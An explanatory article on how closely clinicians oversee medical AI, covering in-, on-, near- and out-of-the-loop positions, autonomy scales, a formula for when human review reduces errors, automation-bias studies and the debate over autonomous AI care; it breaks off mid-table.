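# How far clinicians can step back from medical AI, and where they can be absent

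## The positions a human can take relative to a clinical AI system

Clinical AI is software that uses information about a patient to estimate a risk, interpret a test, draft a document, hold a conversation or carry out a step of treatment. Some of it is predictive, such as a model that scores each hospital patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so that staff can attend first to patients with high scores. Some is generative and produces text or speech, such as a reply to a patient's message. Clinicians usually use both kinds as aids, reviewing the output and deciding what to do with it. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on the quality of health care, calls the clinician in this arrangement the "final filter". It adds that the arrangement assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, and that they do not always do so.

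Some systems already work without that filter. The American Medical Association maintains the codes that US doctors use for billing, and the 2025 edition of its *Appendix S* gives retinal imaging as an example of a service in which software reaches a diagnosis and a physician does not have to interpret the image. A programme in Utah lets AI models refill prescriptions (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026, *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*). Older and simpler devices have long gone further. Pacemakers and implanted defibrillators sense, decide and act on the heart for years without a clinician taking part in each decision (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026, *Surgery 4.0*).

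Guidance has mostly not caught up. Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, examined nine Singaporean regulatory and professional documents and found that the national guidelines on AI in health care do not help a hospital decide when full automation is appropriate. In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II argues that oversight of medical AI relies too heavily on individual clinicians reviewing each recommendation. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, goes further and argues that relying on clinicians in this way shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and cannot serve as a failsafe for patients. If these critics are even partly right, it matters what else could replace the clinician's review,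 for which tasks, and for how long.

### The loop and four places to stand

According to *Let Me Take Over*, the "loop" in these phrases may come from control theory, where a system measures its state, adjusts itself towards a desired one, and measures again. A thermostat does this with room temperature. In a clinic the loop has five steps. The software receives data, such as an image, a blood result or a patient's answers. It turns them into an output, which may be a score, a diagnosis, a dose or a draft. A person or a machine acts on the output. The patient then gets better, gets worse or stays the same. Finally, somebody compares the outcome with the output and corrects the patient's treatment or the software.

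A clinician can enter at any of these steps, and the timing determines what they can still prevent. A doctor who steps in between the system's output and the action can stop a wrong dose, while one who arrives after the outcome can treat the effects of that dose and protect the next patient.

A human is *in the loop* when they approve, change or reject each output before it takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this person to a gate, because no decision comes out without the human contribution. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts without prior approval while the human follows its work and can intervene or correct it soon afterwards. Baum and Laux compare this person to a switch, because the process runs by default and the person can redirect it. The two positions can look similar on screen, but software that waits for a click before it proceeds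 puts the human in the loop, while software that proceeds unless someone vetoes it within thirty seconds puts the human on the loop.

A human is *near the loop* when nobody monitors individual cases, but the patient, the staff or the system can reach a competent person within a stated time. A human is *out of the loop* when nobody is assigned to handle individual cases and people oversee only the system's design, its permission to operate and its overall results.

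One chest X-ray shows the difference. Suppose a family doctor sends a sixty-year-old man with a cough for an X-ray, and the software misses a small nodule and drafts a report that his lungs are clear.

With a radiologist in the loop, the AI's draft report goes no further until the radiologist has looked at the image, edited the text and signed it. *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes this as the most common form of human involvement once a radiology department has adopted AI. If the AI misses a nodule, the radiologist may miss it too, but someone qualified does look at the image.

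With a radiologist on the loop, the report reaches the family doctor as soon as the software has finished. The radiologist monitors the reports through the day, opens the images that look odd and sends out corrections. A patient may hear at noon that his lungs are clear and get a phone call in the evening correcting that result.

When a radiologist is near the loop, nobody watches the cases as they come through. If the radiographer who took the image notices a shadow that the report does not mention, they ring the duty radiologist, who has to answer within thirty minutes. The software may also have a rule for handing over images that it cannot classify with confidence. Either kind of handover is an *escalation*. If neither the radiographer nor the software escalates an image with a nodule, the radiologist never learns about the patient.

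When everyone is out of the loop, there is no radiologist to call. Each month, a hospital team counts the cancers later found in patients whose X-rays the software had cleared, and the team can change the software or switch it off. Whether this man's nodule is found in time depends on his symptoms and his family doctor.

These names are not standard. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026) reviewed 134 studies in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* and report that the field lacks a common terminology; some writers add humans "over", "under" and "along" the loop. A diagram from AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, shows "in", "on" and "out", with nothing between "on" and "out". "Near the loop" has no settled definition, so the one above is a working definition, and it overlaps with what others call "on". For example, Poursoltan and colleagues classify a telephone system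 as on the loop when it talks to patients and escalates some conversations for later review. They also have an "automated" category, in which people still resolve the cases that the software escalates. Much of that category is near the loop by the working definition, provided that somebody has committed to answering within a known time.

Baum and Laux stretch "on the loop" in the other direction, to include weekly audits that can change only future decisions and limits that a human sets before the system starts. Under the four positions above, both belong out of the loop, since neither lets anyone intervene in an individual patient's case. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) reserves "on the loop" for low-risk systems, which mixes a description of the human's position with a recommendation about when that position is acceptable. It seems better to keep the two separate,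 because a nurse who watches an automatic insulin pump is on the loop however dangerous insulin may be.

### Five parts of distance

The four positions are coarse. A radiologist who answers in two minutes and one who answers in two days are both near the loop if the hospital has stated those times. Measuring the five parts of the *distance* between the human and the decision gives a more precise description.

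- The share of cases seen runs from every case, through a sample or only the flagged cases, down to none.
- Review comes either before the action or after it. Delay alone does not settle which: if a department holds a night's reports until a radiologist has gone through them in the morning, the review still comes before the action. Baum and Laux make the same point when they ask whether a human can intervene before the output takes effect.
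- Response time is the time between a call for help and the moment when a competent person starts to deal with the case. It means little until one sets it against the speed of the harm. Thirty minutes is short for a lung nodule and far too long for a lung that has collapsed and is pressing on the heart.
- Competence covers training and also power. Price, in an interview with Michigan Law, warns against picturing the human in the loop as a trained expert with time to spare. A commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, which Duke Health's *Comment* summarises, sets four conditions for real oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. A doctor who answers the phone at once but cannot recall a report is further away than the phone suggests.
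- The interval between checks is the time for which a system runs before somebody examines its results as a whole. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate the correction of single outputs in real time from oversight of pooled data over days or weeks. In their hospital example a senior radiologist audits decisions and a safety officer watches for *performance drift*, a change in the system's accuracy as patients, equipment, practice or software change.

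A clinician can be close to a system in one respect and far from it in another. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) introduced g-AMIE, a system that interviews patients but is barred from giving them individual medical advice. A primary care physician then reviews every case before any diagnosis or plan reaches the patient. But the physician does not sit in on the interview, so if the patient mentions something urgent, how quickly anyone responds depends on how soon someone opens the file.

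In an example from Gaube and colleagues, software estimates the probability of a brain bleed from a head scan, and either radiologists or emergency clinicians review its findings. An emergency doctor who looks at every scan within a minute is very close to the system in share, timing and response time, but far from it in competence when a bleed is so faint that only a specialist in brain imaging would recognise it.

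### What the published scales leave out

Several groups have ranked medical systems by autonomy, usually on the model of self-driving cars. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels for medical agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out several steps with software tools. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) applies a five-level scale to robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* describes that scale's levels in words. The third scale, in the AMA's *CPT Appendix S* (revised in May 2026), is used for billing. It classes software as assistive if it supplies relevant data without drawing conclusions, augmentative if it derives a new measure such as a risk score, and autonomous if it produces its own clinical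 interpretation. The last column of the table matches each level to the four positions.

| Scale | Level | What the human does | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical agents (Zhu and colleagues) | 1, assisted | Confirms every decision | In |
| | 2, cooperative | Reviews the combined result before clinical action | In |
| | 3, fully autonomous | Handles exceptions | Near or out |
| Surgical robots (Lee and colleagues) | 1 | Controls the robot continuously | Operates directly |
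| | 2 and 3 | Approves the plan or task, then supervises | In, then on |
| | 4 and 5 | Does little or nothing during surgery | Near or out |
| Billing (AMA) | Assistive, augmentative | Interprets the output or uses it in a wider judgment | In |
| | Autonomous I | Implements or rejects a recommendation | In |
| | Autonomous II | Has a chance to stop the action beforehand | On |
| | Autonomous III | Oversees treatment that continues unless someone steps in | On or further away |

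The AMA uses "autonomous" broadly enough to include Level I software, which makes a recommendation and leaves the decision to a physician. In the narrower sense that matters for patients, *autonomous AI* is a system whose output takes effect without a clinician's approval of the individual case, which excludes Level I. The AMA's wording suits its purpose. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* explains that the categories describe the machine's work relative to the physician's, which is what a payer needs to know. The CPT Editorial Panel has accepted 43 codes classified under the taxonomy, in fields that include ophthalmology and insulin dosing, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

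Level II software must allow "a reasonable opportunity to negate the impending action", but the AMA does not say how long that is. Ten seconds might be reasonable for one action and a day for another. For Level III, the AMA expects physicians to review performance, typically over several interventions, but does not say how often.

Zhu and colleagues' scale has a different gap, because the step from Level 1 to Level 2 gives the software more initiative but leaves the clinician in the same position, before the action. Level 3 covers a whole workflow, from checking image quality through diagnosis to scheduling the follow-up, and Zhu and colleagues write that no current system fully reaches it. Software can act alone and still fall short of Level 3 because its task is narrow, as when it reads one retinal photograph and issues a result. The scale also sets no time limit for a human to pick up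 an exception.

Lee and colleagues placed 42 of 49 surgical robots at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. One of the three at Level 3 mills bone for joint replacements while the surgeon watches. Gumbs and colleagues put robotic bone milling at level 4 of a closely related scale. The disagreement is easier to understand if the task is divided into four functions. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists them, from an international technical report on medical electrical equipment, as generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an option. The milling robot's software generates a plan and the robot executes it, while the surgeon selects the plan and monitors the cutting. A single level has to combine all four functions, and the two groups combined them differently. Neither level indicates how quickly the surgeon must be able to stop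 the cutter. Lee and colleagues also caution that the level of autonomy is not a measure of risk, because risk depends on the procedure.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends replacing the single label with separate reports of four things: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without continuous human input, and who approves, overrides and is accountable for it. The third comes closest to measuring how long a clinician can be absent, but it would have to be given in minutes or days to help decide whether a clinician can leave the room.

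### Measuring the errors

Distance matters because systems make mistakes. These are either *false positives*, which are alarms about a disease the patient does not have, or *false negatives*, which are all-clears for a patient who has the disease. The table shows invented results for 1,000 chest X-rays, 50 from people with a disease and 950 from people without it.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
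|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the image | 45 | 95 (false positives) | 140 |
| Software clears the image | 5 (false negatives) | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 855 of 950, also 90%. Even with both at 90%, only 45 of the 140 flagged patients, about a third, are ill. This is because healthy people greatly outnumber ill people in this group, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

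An all-clear is also less reliable when more of the patients are ill. In the table, 5 of the 860 cleared patients are ill, or 0.6%. If software with the same sensitivity and specificity examined 1,000 people of whom 500 had the disease, 50 of the 500 people it cleared would be ill, or 10%. A hospital therefore cannot rely on another hospital's results without studying its own patients. One way to do this is what Poursoltan and colleagues call silent deployment, in which the software runs on real cases, staff do not see its output, and researchers later compare that output with what happened. A hospital can also change the threshold at which the software raises an alarm. Lowering it usually catches more disease but produces more false alarms.

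All of these figures depend on knowing who was really ill, and a clinician's opinion is an imperfect guide to that. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the human reviewers. An *override*, in which a human rejects or changes an output, therefore does not prove that the software was wrong.

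The human's position determines which of the errors in the table they could catch. A radiologist who reads all 1,000 images could find both the false alarms and the missed patients. A radiologist who reads only the 140 flagged images can dismiss the 95 false alarms but will not see the five missed patients. A duty radiologist near the loop will see one of those five only if something prompts someone to call.

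## What a clinician adds by reviewing every output

A clinician who reviews every output has a chance to catch every error. But reviewers miss some errors and occasionally change correct outputs, so review can leave patients with more errors than the software made.

### Review as a filter

Let A be the system's accuracy, meaning the share of its outputs that are right. Let d be the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects a wrong output, and o the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one. Without review, the share of wrong outputs is 1 − A. With review, errors reach patients in two ways. The reviewer lets some wrong outputs through, which contributes (1 − A) × (1 − d), and turns some right outputs into wrong ones, which contributes A × o. Review lowers the number of errors only if these two together come to less than 1 − A, which simplifies to:

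(1 − A) × d > A × o

The left side is the share of outputs the reviewer repairs, and the right side is the share the reviewer damages. The table applies this to 1,000 outputs from each of two invented systems.

| | A = 90%, d = 50%, o = 3% | A = 99%, d = 30%, o = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 50 | 3 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 27 | 9.9 |
| Wrong after review | 77 | 16.9 |
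| Change in error rate | 10% to 7.7% | 1% to 1.69% |

The reviewer of the more accurate system spoils right outputs only a third as often as the other reviewer, but still introduces more errors than they correct, because 990 of the outputs are right and only ten are wrong. For review to reduce errors overall, a reviewer has to be more than 9 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one if the system is 90% accurate, and more than 99 times as likely if it is 99% accurate. A reviewer who corrects 30% of the more accurate system's errors would have to spoil fewer than about three in every thousand right outputs.

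The formula counts all errors equally, although some do much more harm than others. In the right-hand column, the reviewer removes three errors and adds about ten, so review still benefits patients if the average error removed is more than 3.3 times as harmful as the average error added. That could easily be true if the reviewer prevents overdoses but causes a few unnecessary follow-up scans.

Reviewers may also know things that the system does not, such as that a patient stopped taking a drug last week. Their knowledge of the hospital matters too, because the system's accuracy can change from one hospital to the next. The Regulatory Review recounts the legal scholar Price's example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others. It had learned to recognise features of the first hospital's surroundings. Review may therefore be well worth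 having where a system is less accurate than its developer advertises, even if it would look pointless at the advertised accuracy.

Finally, d depends on A. AHRQ describes "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor a system poorly when it is highly reliable, and warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if a model rarely errs. If so, reviewers of a more reliable system would have fewer errors to catch and would also catch a smaller share of them. AHRQ doesn't quantify this effect, and experiments are a poor guide to its size because researchers usually plant many errors to have enough to count. A doctor who meets an error in every third case may be more vigilant than one who meets an error in every hundredth.

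### How often reviewers resist wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own judgment or the evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice. Automation bias lowers d in the formula.

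*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes the best-known medical experiment, a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had produced the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and for only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But no real product would be wrong in 30% of cases, and radiologists may respond differently to a tool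 they have used for years than to supposed advice from a new one.

Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. The groups were small, but as in the mammography study, the result depended a great deal on who the reviewer was.

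*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists' estimates of whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI support, the pathologists switched to the AI's side of the threshold only 67 times, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. They abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, although time pressure made the resulting errors larger. Giving reviewers more time may therefore make these errors smaller but not less frequent.

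Newer trials use language models, which give advice as fluent argument instead of a category or a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and named the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and named the correct diagnosis first in 90.5%. Since these averages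 include three cases without planted errors, the drop in the other three was probably steeper.

Neither of these LLM scores separates d from o. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report enough counts in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* to calculate both. They built CORA, a system that looks up passages in dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites them to support its answer. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. After each answer, they saw CORA's choice and its sources, judged whether the sources supported that choice, and could revise their own answer.

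CORA's help raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the physicians did less well as a check on CORA. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians reached the right answer in 31 of those, so d was about 34%. CORA was right in the other 644, and the physicians reached a wrong answer in 67 of those, so o was about 10%. If one treats the physicians as reviewers of CORA, their review raised the error rate from 12.5% to 17.4%.

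Reviewers can trust a system too much or too little. In 48 of CORA's 92 errors, the physician had started with the right answer, and kept it in 31. In the other 44, the physician had also started with a wrong answer, and none went on to find the right one. Reviewers are of little use against errors they would make themselves. With o, 61 of the 67 spoiled answers came from physicians who were wrong at first and stayed wrong after seeing the right answer. Such resistance seems common. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject find that people override algorithmic advice even after learning it is more accurate, and that experts do so most.

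The CORA study is a limited test of clinical review. The physicians answered written questions, so they could not draw on knowledge of a patient, and the researchers used only questions for which CORA had found enough evidence. The physicians also committed to an answer before they saw CORA's. In a clinic, they would often see the AI's draft first, which may make it harder to form an independent view.

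### Attempts to make reviewers better

The evidence is discouraging for one obvious remedy, having the system explain itself. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Chanda and colleagues found something similar with citations. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source did. A passage about the right disease can seem to support an answer when it does not. The numbers are small, however, and the researchers did not assign the quality of the citations at random.

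Telling reviewers which outputs to doubt helps. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic-light colour that the researchers derived from the judgments of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Some of the improvement probably came from the three models, which had in effect done part of the reviewing. In this trial too, half of the recommendations were wrong. If a system errs once in a hundred cases, even a good warning signal will mostly flag correct outputs, and the reviewer may learn to ignore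 it.

The effort of correcting an error also affects whether reviewers correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. The task was not medical, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, makes the related point that people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify independently. A doctor can check a drafted sentence about a patient's allergy against the record in seconds, but may have nothing to check a model's estimate of a 14% sepsis risk against.

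One trial in real consultations is more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes which physicians had received a chatbot's assessment beforehand, and did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot. But comparing notes does not measure how many wrong suggestions they caught, so d remains unknown.

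### Price's case against relying on the reviewer

Price objects to relying on individual clinicians, who he argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025) are poorly prepared for the role. In his interview with Michigan Law, he says that many clinicians don't have time to double-check, that people come to defer to a machine that does a fairly good job, and that many doctors finished their training without learning how algorithms fail. Some hospitals now run courses on the subject.

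Even a well-trained reviewer would miss some faults. If software misses more disease in one ethnic group than in others, a doctor who sees one patient at a time cannot observe this, because the pattern appears only in pooled results. The product's documents may not help either. The Regulatory Review reports Price's figure that fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their data. If a reviewer does notice a problem, colleagues elsewhere may never hear of it. Price writes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed and that health systems have no obvious way to share the ones they find.

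Price's other argument is that requiring review limits who can benefit from medical AI, and it would hold even if reviewers caught every error. Medical AI could help people who have no specialist nearby. But a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work and still needs an ophthalmologist to confirm each answer is of no use to a clinic without one. That clinic's patients may get no examination at all if they can't get an unreviewed result.

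The experiments support the claim that reviewers miss many errors, but the formula shows that even a mediocre reviewer can do a lot of good when the system makes enough errors. Speech-recognition software that drafts clinical notes is one such system. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites a finding that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. When errors are this common, it hardly matters that a reviewer occasionally spoils a correct sentence. Price's case is strongest for systems that are already accurate and for places where no suitable reviewer exists.

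He does not propose to remove clinicians at once. While they remain in the loop, he wants hospitals and regulators to define exactly what clinicians are there to do, since explaining a result kindly to a patient and checking that result are different jobs. In the longer term, he wants developers to test systems with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples once the systems are in use.

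### Four conditions and a working day

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen agree with Price that a clinician's presence is not enough. Price wants to rely on clinicians less, but they want to make clinicians' judgment an effective safeguard by securing four conditions: knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, gives their more formal names as epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness. As Duke Health summarises the argument, institutions have to design oversight into the clinical and technical environment, from a system's purchase to its retirement, instead of counting on individual vigilance.

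The conditions can be read as factors of d, the share of errors that review corrects. To correct an error, a reviewer has to notice it, which takes knowledge and time, then decide to overrule the system, which takes authority, and then change what happens to the patient. If a reviewer notices 70% of errors, acts on 90% of those and succeeds 80% of the time, d is about 50%. A weakness at any step limits d, so a hospital that trains its doctors but makes it difficult to overrule the system may gain very little.

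Of the four, the ability to intervene is the easiest to secure for a clinician in the loop, because nothing happens until they approve the output. Authority is harder to secure. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. She can overrule the tool, but then she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy, and she may be liable if the tool was right. Accepting the output is less trouble, even when it leads to an unnecessary procedure.

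It is also hard to give doctors the knowledge they need to challenge an AI. *The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare* argues that continuous training in digital skills adds to doctors' burdens and creates a false sense of security, since not all of them will be able to rebut an AI's output. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training and still did worse when the advice was wrong. However, both groups had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

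Review also takes time. *For the record* gives a mean of 4.5 minutes for a clinician to edit one AI-drafted note in simulation. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and the software produces one output for each. At that rate, careful review takes 90 minutes a day. If the software is 90% accurate and the doctor catches half of its errors, those 90 minutes catch one error, which many clinics would consider worthwhile. If the software is 99% accurate and the doctor catches 30% of its errors, catching one takes 25 hours of review, spread over almost 17 working days. If the doctor also spoils 1% of right outputs (*o* = 1%), that is about three spoiled outputs in the same period.

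Real clinics also use several AI tools and receive a stream of messages, and AI-drafted replies have not reliably saved clinicians the time needed to review them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies to patients, in which doctors with access to AI drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found inconsistent time savings in live pilots, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

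Clinicians in these studies did not approve everything blindly. In the pilots they edited nearly every draft before sending it. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting for 16 weeks. They started from a blank reply for 42% of 919 messages, and only about a quarter of all the messages kept more than a tenth of the AI's text. But clinicians rewrote so much partly because the drafts were not very good, and they have less reason to do so as drafts improve.

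The pressure is greatest where there are the fewest staff. According to a Lancet paper extracted in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?*, clinicians in many low-income and middle-income countries care for extraordinarily large numbers of patients with little time and few diagnostic resources. A doctor there who sees 60 patients a day, again an assumed figure, would need four and a half hours for the same review, and no hospital will set that time aside. The doctor will either skim, which lowers d further, or review fewer outputs and give each one proper attention.

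## Whether AI alone does better than a doctor using AI

If doctors can add errors when they review an accurate system's work, patients might be better off when doctors leave some tasks entirely to the system. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue this in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. They expect AI working alone to give better care than doctors do, whether or not the doctors use AI.

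### The argument and its authors

The argument has three steps:

1. AI will consistently outperform physicians at some of medicine's thinking tasks. The authors name five at which they say it already rivals or outperforms them: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. Where AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, it is also better than the two together.
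3. Keeping a human in or on the loop to correct the AI is therefore likely to make care worse at those tasks.

The argument excludes surgery and other physical procedures. It also excludes radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians. For the rest, the synopsis includes a forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for real use "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". But in Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel says that questions of regulation, liability and payment need answers before such systems can spread.

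Two of the four authors could profit if regulators and insurers accepted care without a doctor. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI and has a stake in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company. His son Neal is Curai's chief executive. This is a reason to look closely at which studies the authors accept, though it doesn't make their argument wrong. They dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. The objection is fair, but their main evidence about doctors and AI working together is a meta-analysis of experiments published before July 2023, most of which used even older kinds of AI.

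### AI against physicians

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, 2026) compared physicians with OpenAI's o1 series, early reasoning models that work through a problem before answering. Five of the six experiments used written cases. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, against 34% for physicians using conventional resources in an earlier study. On six diagnostic cases, it scored 97% and the physicians 74%, although with so few cases this difference could be due to chance.

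The sixth experiment used the records of 76 real patients from an emergency department in Boston. The o1 model and two attending physicians each listed possible diagnoses from the text available at three points in each patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table gives the share of cases in which a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

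| Point in the stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was widest at triage, when the least information was available. By admission, one physician performed almost as well as the model. Both physicians worked from text alone, so they could not see how ill a patient looked.

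The models were already old when the paper appeared in Science. Its preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, dates from December 2024, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and several successors. The paper shows how much scores can change in one model generation. On the five management cases, o1-preview scored 89% and GPT-4 scored 42%. On the six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 had already scored 92%, which left little room for improvement.

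Other comparisons favour AI, but often under conditions that handicap the doctors. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, lists several, including one in which Google's AMIE system and 20 primary care physicians interviewed actors playing patients in 159 scenarios. AMIE put the right diagnosis first in 78% of scenarios and the physicians did so in 66%, but everyone had to use typed chat, which the physicians were not used to. In a Microsoft study of 56 difficult cases, which Emanuel and colleagues cite, an AI system was right about four times as often as physicians were. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), those physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or internet access.

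Another cited study covered 461 real cases at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports that the AI's treatment recommendations were optimal in 77.1% of cases and the physicians' in 67.1%. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises what appears to be the same study. The patients had simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary, and the AI gave no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. An AI that can decline hard cases may do well on the rest, but someone still has to treat the patients in the cases it declines.

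*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader review, of 4,609 clinical studies of language models, that is less favourable to AI. The models beat their human comparators in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of the models were presumably older than o1, so newer ones might win more often. So far, though, AI has come close to being "consistently" better mainly on written cases.

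### AI against the pair

The claim that adding a doctor to a better AI makes the results worse comes largely from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. To compare different tasks, it measures differences in performance in standard deviations, where about 0.5 counts as medium. Humans with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone, but 0.23 worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

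*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the average combines two opposite results. In experiments where the human was better than the AI, the pair beat the human by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54.

These experiments mostly used AI that classifies or predicts. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers and found similar results. Human-AI pairs did better than humans alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. But only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone, and results varied widely between experiments. AI agents also did nearly all of the searching and data extraction, with only small checks by the researchers.

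Studies of physicians show the same ordering. The table covers the two most recent studies and three others listed in the Nature Medicine comment: two randomised trials led by Ethan Goh and a study by McDuff and colleagues.

| Study | Participants and task | Model | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
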